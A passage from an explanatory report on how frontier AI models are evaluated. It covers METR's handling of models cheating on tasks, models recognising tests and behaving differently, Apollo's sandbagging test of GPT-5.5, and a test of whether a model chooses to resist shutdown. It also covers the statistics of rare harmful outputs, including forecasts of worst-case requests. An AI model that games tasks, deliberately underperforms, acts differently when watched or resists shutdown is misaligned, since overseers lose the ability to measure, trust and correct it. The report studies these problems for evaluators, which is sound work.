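| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways to score cheating is satisfactory. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out produces the middle estimate, but removes all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the upper end of that estimate is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

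METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside check that relies on the developer's scores is less independent than it looks. An argument from trends will also fail if a model jumps ahead of the trend, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed its trend for hacking tasks.

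AISI is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Those two models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with the small 2.5-million-token budget. AISI estimated a 14-hour time horizon with a larger budget, but the longest task in the set takes a person only 12 hours.

Evaluators can write harder tasks, but these are slow and expensive to make. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a properly difficult hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 with just five tasks over 10 business days, concentrating on long and difficult work. A few good tasks may reveal more about a very strong model than 200 easy ones, although results from only five depend heavily on chance. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving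 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. This evaluation awareness is an even more direct problem for propensity evaluations. For instance, Astra's perfect record on the test closest to the Hugging Face break-in would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use if Astra had recognised the test.

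A model can recognise a test without acting any differently, so researchers have to establish both that it recognises the test and that it changes its behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined these questions separately in eight experiments on 37 open models, which anyone can download. It also examined whether the models were only reacting to format. Test questions often look different from ordinary requests, and a model could tell them apart by layout without recognising that someone was assessing it.

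The models' internal signals of awareness persisted when the researchers rewrote the prompts, and the researchers could change those signals by intervening inside the models. This is evidence that the models were reacting to more than the prompts' layout. But the researchers also warn that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which aspect of awareness was measured.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) raises a related problem with the evaluation-awareness rates that developers publish. A model might think a request is testing its skill, or testing whether it will refuse. These beliefs can affect its behaviour differently, but a single overall rate combines them. A developer could therefore halve the rate while the cases that matter most remain.

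Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same but varied whom the models believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Those employees are the people most likely to be testing the models, so a company's own tests could slightly understate how readily a model helps a stranger. The experiment doesn't show that any model was trying to pass a test, because the models may simply have been adapting to their audience.

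Developers check whether a model knows it is being tested partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, access to this reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising its models in training for what they write there, since doing so would pressure them to hide their intentions. The method may be becoming less useful, though. Transluce found that older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the laboratory, said this was "no longer visible" in newer ones. The newer models may have stopped noticing tests, or they may notice them without writing about it.

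### Deliberate underperformance

A model's awareness that it is being tested becomes a more serious problem if the model uses it to hide what it can do. Researchers have observed this behavior, called sandbagging, mostly in experiments that give the model a reason to do badly, so the results don't show how often it would happen in an ordinary evaluation.

OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo set up the test so that the model understood high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Apollo found no such signs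 in the comparison samples.

The scores are good evidence that the threat didn't make GPT-5.5 do worse here, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real, because in about half the samples it may have treated the situation as a test of honesty. The questions were easy for the model, so a drop in its scores would have stood out. But on a task no model has ever managed, a low score looks the same whether the model can't do it or won't.

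In METR's ordinary tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating raised the model's scores, so the tests overstated its abilities rather than understated them. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch and report such open misbehaviour, it would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

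Even a clean record can reasonably cause concern, because a model that has stopped misbehaving and one that hides its misbehavior well would produce the same record. METR concluded that traditional testing before release can't distinguish the two and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

Google DeepMind's researchers note that strong elicitation, or trying hard to draw out a model's abilities, helps verify that nobody has altered the model to fail the tests while keeping the capability. It's less clear how well this would work against a model that resisted the effort, and failing to draw out more ability doesn't prove there was none to find.

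### When tests overstate the danger

Errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example when the model cheats. GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR's reviewers removed the successes it had gained by exploiting flaws in the tasks. A model may also have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra's ExploitBench score. Evaluation awareness can have this effect too, because a model that believes a request is only an exercise may help with something it would otherwise refuse.

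Random errors in one part of a measurement can bias the result. METR found that about 80% of its estimates of task length fell within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated, so a model that completes them gets credit for longer work than it did. One rough correction lowers the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Having the models attempt the same tasks more often wouldn't help, because the error is in the estimated lengths.

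Test tasks are also tidier than most work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in practice. METR partly agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and says agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

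These findings are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that a model can take over. They are weaker evidence that a model is safe, because an employer needs reliable work and an attacker may need only one success. An assistant that botches two out of three reports isn't worth employing, but a hacking agent with the same failure rate, at $10 an attempt, costs about $30 per successful attack. The attacker loses much of this advantage if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, or if it is expensive to tell which attempt succeeded, as with a biological design.

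## What does a clean test say about a billion uses?

Suppose a developer has avoided all these biases. Its testers tried hard, and the model didn't recognise the test. They watched for one unwanted behaviour, such as an agent deleting files that its user wanted to keep, and never saw it. They still don't know how often it will happen after release, because a test with a few thousand cases will usually miss something that happens once in 100,000.

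Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that the company's agents made in August 2026, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 94% chance of containing no blocked ones.

### How much room a clean result leaves

If every trial has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance that all *m* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is about 5%, and for any higher *p* it is lower. A tester who sees 3,000 clean trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

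The same reasoning works for any number of trials. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*mp*</sup>, which equals 5% when *mp* is about 3. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *m* clean trials is about 3/*m*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

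| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses, at that rate | Expected failures in a billion uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 |

To be confident of less than one expected failure in a billion uses, a developer would need about 3 billion clean trials, three times the number of uses. No developer can run that many for a model with a billion uses a day.

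The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, not a prediction. After 3,000 clean trials, the true number of failures in a billion uses could be a million or zero. A developer may have good reasons to expect a number near zero, such as the record of a similar model, but those reasons have to come from outside the test.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They mention a study in which one OpenAI model never misgraded work in 2,800 runs, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 930. Their main example is a small model that occasionally writes code with a security flaw. They wanted to know whether further training had made the flaw rarer, but 2,000 answers from either version typically contained no flaws. They needed a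 few hundred thousand answers to establish that the training had worked.

Clean results are much more useful for common failures than for rare ones. Kaur calculated the chance of a clean result on a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts has only a 0.5% chance of a clean result. The chance rises to 59% if the model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, and to 95% if it fails on 1 in 10,000. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that existing benchmarks are big enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

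The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so it can make a test look more informative than it is. Testers often write prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*, where *g* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. The correction is approximate, but related prompts always make a clean result less informative.

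The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of request that the test left out. A model that passes 3,000 prompts in English could still fail every prompt in Welsh.

Readers often can't work out the bound themselves. They need the number of trials, because a score of 0% after 300 trials allows for a much higher true harm rate than 0% after 300,000. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate.

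### From a rate to a number of failures

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* uses, the expected number of failures is *n* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million uses, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%. The average is still one because the cases with two or more failures offset the 37% with none. After 3 million uses, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95%.

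Which figure matters more depends on the harm. The developer should look at the expected total if each failure wastes an hour of somebody's work, but the chance of even one failure is more important if it could start an epidemic.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

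This calculation only works if the rate and the number of uses refer to the same kind of request. Suppose testers find that a model helps with one in a million requests for a scam. They should multiply that rate by the number of requests for scams, not by the total number of messages. If one in 10,000 of 2.5 billion daily messages asked for a scam, there would be 250,000 such requests a day, and the model would help with one every four days on average.

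The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave models 90 risky prompts 100 times each. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B failed 1,262 times per 100,000 answers when only harmful answers counted, and 7,821 times when failures to refuse and gibberish counted too. Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B on the narrow definition but only two and a half times as often on the broad one. A developer can therefore change its predicted number of failures severalfold by choosing a different definition.

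### Why the average rate is not enough

Two models can have the same average failure rate and still pose quite different risks. An "even" model might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each request, while a "patchy" model always fails on certain requests, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the total, and never on the rest.

| Test or attack | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result when testers ask 10,000 random requests once each | 37% | 37% |
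| Chance of a clean result when testers ask 100 random requests 100 times each | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of at least one failure when someone repeats one random request 10,000 times | 63% | 0.01% |
| Chance of failure per try for someone who has found the patchy model's weak spot | 0.01% | 100% |

Testing each request once can't tell these models apart. Testing 100 requests 100 times each produces just as many answers but will almost always miss the patchy model's problem. An attacker could get what they wanted from the even model by repeating a request. Repetition wouldn't help against the patchy model, but once somebody found the request that worked, it would work every time. The developer could then block that request, whereas the even model has no particular request to block.

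Real models fall somewhere in between. To find out where, testers need each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers the request once. They can estimate this by sending the same request many times.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. One request was for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they collected one answer with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. An automated judge decided which were harmful.

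| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per request revealed a problem with about 5 of the 313 requests, while testing it with 10,000 answers per request revealed a problem with about 232. The model refused most of these requests nearly every time. It looked exactly as safe as Qwen2.5-7B with one answer per request, but clearly less safe with 10,000.

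Mistakes by the judge could explain part of the increase, since a count of very rare failures is reliable only if the judge's errors are even rarer. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never did anything wrong. The judge was probably more accurate than this, because it flagged only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, which implies an error rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 on that model's answers. It might have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

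The chance of getting a harmful answer depends on how a request is worded as well as how often it is repeated. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer about 1 time in 5,000 when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most effective rewrite, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 45%. This is the highest of 25 versions, so it isn't typical, but an attacker would also keep the version that worked best. A low chance of a harmful answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request in other words.

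Published results can blur the difference between how many prompts produce harmful answers and how many answers are harmful. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. It did note that one of the four prompts produced harmful answers about half the time. Users receive individual answers, so the share of harmful answers would have been more useful for predicting what happens after release.

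### Measuring rare failures with fewer trials

Angell and colleagues needed more than 3 million answers per model, which would be very expensive for a large model working on long tasks. Importance sampling can reduce that number. Testers take answers from a less safe variant of the model, which fails more often, and then correct for the difference between the two models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variant gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000. The testers weight each harmful answer by the probability that the released model would write exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the variant would. An answer that the released model is a thousand times less likely to write gets a weight of 0.001. If the 100 weights average 0.001, they add up to 0.1, so the released model's estimated failure rate is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The testers would have needed about a million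 answers from the released model to see 100 failures directly.

In symbols, for *k* answers from the variant, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*k*) × Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*h*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of answer *i*, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant has some chance of producing every harmful answer that the released model could produce.

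Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They couldn't check their estimates for much rarer failures because their direct count covered only 10,000 answers.

The method can go badly wrong if the variant fails in different ways from the released model. For example, the released model's rare failures might be mostly leaked passwords and occasionally scam emails, while the variant writes scam emails all the time and hardly ever leaks a password. The testers would collect plenty of scam emails and get a stable estimate that leaves out most of the real failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Reichherzer and colleagues observed it in coding tasks. On one task, importance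 sampling gave an estimate about one-seventieth of the direct count. On another, a single unusual failure pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count, although that count rested on only five failures.

Testers can instead measure how the failure rate changes across a series of models, from the less safe variant towards the released one, and extend the trend. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, they might expect 0.01% at the next step without observing it. A May 2026 version of this approach, which Reichherzer and colleagues build on, needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling. That saving was for a fairly modest task on one small model. The task was to predict which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries, after it had refused each of them 100 times in a row.

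Reichherzer and colleagues went further by estimating the failure rates. They used about 1,000 graded answers for each estimate, plus a larger number of ungraded ones. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, including some for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Two of the misses were larger, one about eight times too low and the other five times too high. These results are impressive, but they come from versions of a single small model writing short pieces of code. The method also depends on the trend continuing into the range where failures are too rare to see, and testers can't easily check it there.

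Liu and colleagues use the original model rather than a less safe variant. They pause it partway through its answers, make more copies of the unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure, and drop some of the others. If one unfinished answer becomes ten, each copy counts for a tenth as much, so the final estimate is still correct on average. The hard part is judging early which answers are heading for failure.

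A rough estimate can still be useful. Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on two small models, using events as rare as one in a billion whose true probabilities they could check independently. For the rarest events, the 95th-percentile error on one model was a factor of about 16. That is a large error, but a developer that knew a failure rate was between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion would know far more than it could learn from 3,000 clean trials.

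All these methods need access to the model's internal workings or to the probabilities it assigns to each token. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers usually don't. The methods also estimate only failures that somebody has thought to look for. Angell and colleagues left reasoning models and longer conversations to future work, so one can infer little from their results about an agent that works for hours and can fail at any step.

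### Which risks grow with use

Slips are failures nobody intended, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. If a model's use doubles and the mix of tasks stays the same, the expected number of slips doubles. For agents, the number of steps may be a better measure of use than the number of requests, since one request can lead to hundreds of decisions.

Misuse depends on how many people are trying to cause harm and how persistent they are. A company that uses a model to process ten times as many invoices will see more mistakes but hardly any more attackers. But one person with a simple script can make thousands of attempts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that looks completely ineffective after thousands of tries in an evaluation but works after a million in real use.

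Developers therefore need to estimate the number of attacks separately from total use. If 1,000 people each made 100 attempts at an attack, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the expected number of successful attacks is below one. The test attempts would also have to be as good as the real ones, which is probably harder to achieve than running enough of them.

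Layers of safeguards can make testing more manageable. If the model complies with 1 in 1,000 attempts, and a classifier misses 1 in 1,000 of the resulting answers, only one attempt in a million gets through. Testers could check each layer with thousands of trials instead of millions. But multiplying the rates assumes that an attempt that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier, and a clever disguise might well get past both.

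A model's capabilities don't grow with use, and the evidence for them works differently from the evidence for a failure rate. Kaur points out that one reproducible harmful output shows that a model is capable of producing it. But a clean test of any size can't show that the model is incapable, because the testers may not have found the right approach. A developer that wants to argue its model can't do something therefore gains little by running the same test a million times, and would learn more from ten skilled people trying ten different approaches.

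## Can rare failures be forecast from a small test?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a failure rate, and importance sampling can estimate the rate, but both apply only to the kinds of request testers already have. After release, users send requests that nobody has tried, and the riskiest of these may be far more likely to produce a harmful answer than anything in the test. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast the size of this difference. They measure how close a model comes to failing on each test request, track how the highest measurement rises as they add requests, and extend the trend to a much larger number of requests.

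Some extrapolation is hard to avoid when failures are very rare. A developer can have a new model answer real past conversations, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's version of this approach is less informative for rarer behaviours.

### How the forecast works

The method starts with each request's elicitation probability, *p*, which testers can estimate by repeated sampling. If they are looking for one exact answer, they can instead calculate *p* directly from the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's tokens.

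They then convert *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Riskier requests get higher scores. An elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a score of about −2.2, 1% gives about −1.5, and 50% gives about 0.4. To convert a score ψ back to a probability *p*, testers calculate *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)), where exp(*x*) means *e*<sup>*x*</sup>. The result always lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must.

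Next, the testers rank the requests by score. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest score stands for roughly the 1-in-1,000 request and the tenth highest for the 1-in-100 request. If *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. The testers choose the *a* and *b* that best fit the ten highest scores. To forecast *Q*(*n*), the score that one request in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

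*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper prints this formula with a minus sign in front of *b*, which doesn't follow from the line it fits.

As an invented example, suppose the 1-in-100 request scores −1.5 and the 1-in-1,000 request scores −1.0. Then *a* is about −4.6 and *b* is about −11.5, so the score rises by 0.5 each time requests become ten times rarer.

| How rare the request is | Score | Elicitation probability | Where the figure comes from |
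|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 55% | Forecast |

In this example, the ten riskiest requests in a test of 1,000 each have between about a 1% and 7% chance of eliciting a harmful answer. A tester who sent each of them once would see no harmful answers about three times in four and might conclude that the model was safe. But the measured probabilities for those ten requests imply that the riskiest of 100,000 requests would elicit a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

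The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three patterns. When that pattern is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* is close to a straight line at high scores.

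Jones and colleagues had no proof that elicitation probabilities would follow this pattern rather than one of the other two. They argued by analogy with AI training, where a model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power. Searching more requests for the riskiest one is a bit like training for longer, so they expected a similar regularity. The analogy is a reasonable motive for trying the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

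### Three forecasts from one line

Developers can use the line to forecast three different quantities.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* requests. In the example, it is about 37% for 100,000 requests. This is the most relevant figure if attackers share what they find, because the most effective request soon becomes available to all of them.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives a behaviour frequency of about 1 in 540,000. A developer could use this to estimate how many of its users' requests are likely to exceed the threshold.

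*Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* requests once:

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

In the example, about 1,000 of 100,000 requests would have an elicitation probability of at least 1.1%. At least one failure would therefore be almost certain, even though probably no single request would fail more than half the time.

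### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't refuse such work wrote 100,000 requests on each topic, and the researchers removed any that gave away the answer. They split the rest into small tests and much larger simulated deployments, then compared the forecast from each test with the result in the deployment.

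In a separate experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its needs. The model then answered multiple-choice questions that each included an unwanted option, such as resisting a temporary shutdown.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test, which amounts to assuming that −log *p* has a log-normal distribution. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

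| What they forecast | Average error with the straight line | Average error with the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Unwanted choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unwanted choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better on every row. The log-normal method depends mostly on ordinary requests, because these make up most of any test, and it tends to underestimate how high the extreme scores go. Even a moderate underestimate of those scores leads to an enormous underestimate of how many requests exceed a high threshold.

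The forecasts beat a weak method, but some were still far off. For worst-query risk on dangerous information, the tests contained 100 to 1,000 requests and the deployments 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than that, with 72% within a factor of ten of the true value. But if both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

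Larger tests reduced the average forecast error from a factor of about 100 with 100 requests to a factor of about 20 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The direction of an error also matters, because a developer that underestimates a risk may release a model it should have held back. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. But a developer still can't treat its forecast as an upper limit, because the true risk is higher about a third of the time.

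The forecasts are sensitive because a small change in the score can mean a large change in a tiny probability. Suppose the 1-in-100 request scores −3.0 and the 1-in-1,000 request scores −2.8. The line then gives the 1-in-100,000 request an elicitation probability of about 1 in 61,000. If the 1-in-1,000 request scored −2.7 instead, the forecast would be about 1 in 3,500, or 17 times higher. Each line is fitted to only ten scores, so one unusual request in the test can change the forecast this much.

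Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which took little computation. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so this probability is lower than the chance of a useful answer. The researchers therefore ran a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each request and counting those that contained a key term.

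The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But they extended to at most 10,000 requests, and assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest in deployment gave an average error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. The more telling cases were those in which no test request worked more than half the time but one in the deployment did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

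The multiple-choice results look far more accurate, probably in part because a model choosing between two options rarely gives either one a very small probability. The average error rose to 0.19 when no system prompt in the test made the model more than 50% likely to pick the unwanted option. These are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. The researchers also warned that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behaviour on more open-ended tasks.

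An imprecise forecast can still be useful if it leads to better decisions. Jones and colleagues tested this by using forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the true difference between the models was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Forecasts therefore seem more useful for deciding where to look harder than for certifying that a risk is below some limit.

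### From thousands to billions

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, small enough that the researchers could have tested on the whole deployment. This is a sensible way to check a forecast, since nobody can easily measure elicitation probabilities for a billion requests, but it leaves forecasts at that scale, the method's most important use, untested. The researchers thought that extending the forecasts to billions of requests "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a plot with logarithmic scales.

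That seems too optimistic. The ten highest scores cover only about one factor of ten in rarity, however large the test is. With a test of 1,000 requests, a forecast for 100,000 extends the line by two factors of ten, and a forecast for a billion extends it by six. A slight bend in the true curve can cause a much larger error over that distance. The researchers found that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

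They also drew the test and the deployment from the same set of requests, so there was no distribution shift between them. The simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers, whereas real attackers do, and users find new things to do with a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues acknowledged both limits, and hoped that past requests would represent future ones well enough for many kinds of risk.

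They also suggested continuing to forecast after release. A developer could add real requests to the data, check whether the highest scores still follow the line, and estimate how much longer it could run the model before the risk became too high. This would shorten the extrapolation and catch some changes in use. It would help less with a harm that must not happen even once, because the first sign that the forecast was wrong might be the harm itself.

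Better measurements of individual requests could remove some of the noise. Angell and colleagues, who used importance sampling to make those measurements more efficient, also used extreme value theory to forecast worst-query risk. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded harmful requests as the test and the other 70% as the simulated deployment. The forecasts worked, but this was an easy version of the problem because the deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test.

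*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes its estimates as another possible input to these forecasts. But its method measures how often random inputs make a model choose a particular token. The forecasts require the chance that a fixed request produces a harmful answer, so testers would have to adapt the method first. More precise inputs also can't show whether the line stays straight beyond the test.

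### Where the errors come from

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) mathematically traced the forecasts' errors to noise, curvature, and rare kinds of request that the test didn't include.

Noise comes from which requests happen to end up in the test. The method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as the 1-in-1,000 score, but the request that produced it might be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 request. These errors don't quite cancel out, because the top few requests are on average rarer than the method assumes. This makes the fitted line rise too fast.

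Even if the true scores follow a perfectly straight line, a forecast of the highest score in a deployment 100 times the size of the test will be too high on average. It will match the highest score expected from a deployment about 4.6 times larger than the one being forecast. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum derived corrections that remove the bias, but not the random scatter around it. They calculated that, at the sizes they used in one experiment, no forecast of this general type could reduce the average squared noise by more than about half.

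A forecast can be too high or too low if the true scores curve instead of following a straight line. In the invented example, the score rose by 0.5 for each factor of ten, which gave the 1-in-100,000 request a forecast elicitation probability of 37%. If the next two rises were 0.4 and 0.3, the true probability would be 26%. If they were 0.6 and 0.7, it would be 48%. Testers can't be sure which way the scores curve beyond their data.

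The most dangerous errors occur when the test happens to miss a rare kind of request, because the forecast is then too low. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no such request, while a deployment of 100,000 requests will contain about ten. The forecast might then put the worst-query risk at 37% when the true figure is at least 90%. The ten highest scores could still fit a straight line perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

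### What happened with real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on 85,601 English prompts written by real users. The prompts came from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers tested eleven open models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and estimated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

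The forecast was too low for each of the eleven models at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the highest true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Overall, larger models were no more or less predictable than smaller ones. Within the Gemma family, for instance, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

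These results are a serious warning, but they probably understate how well the method would work in careful use. Each test had only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, and the factors are for each model's worst deployment size. Beginning a reply with an offensive word is also a poor proxy for serious harm.

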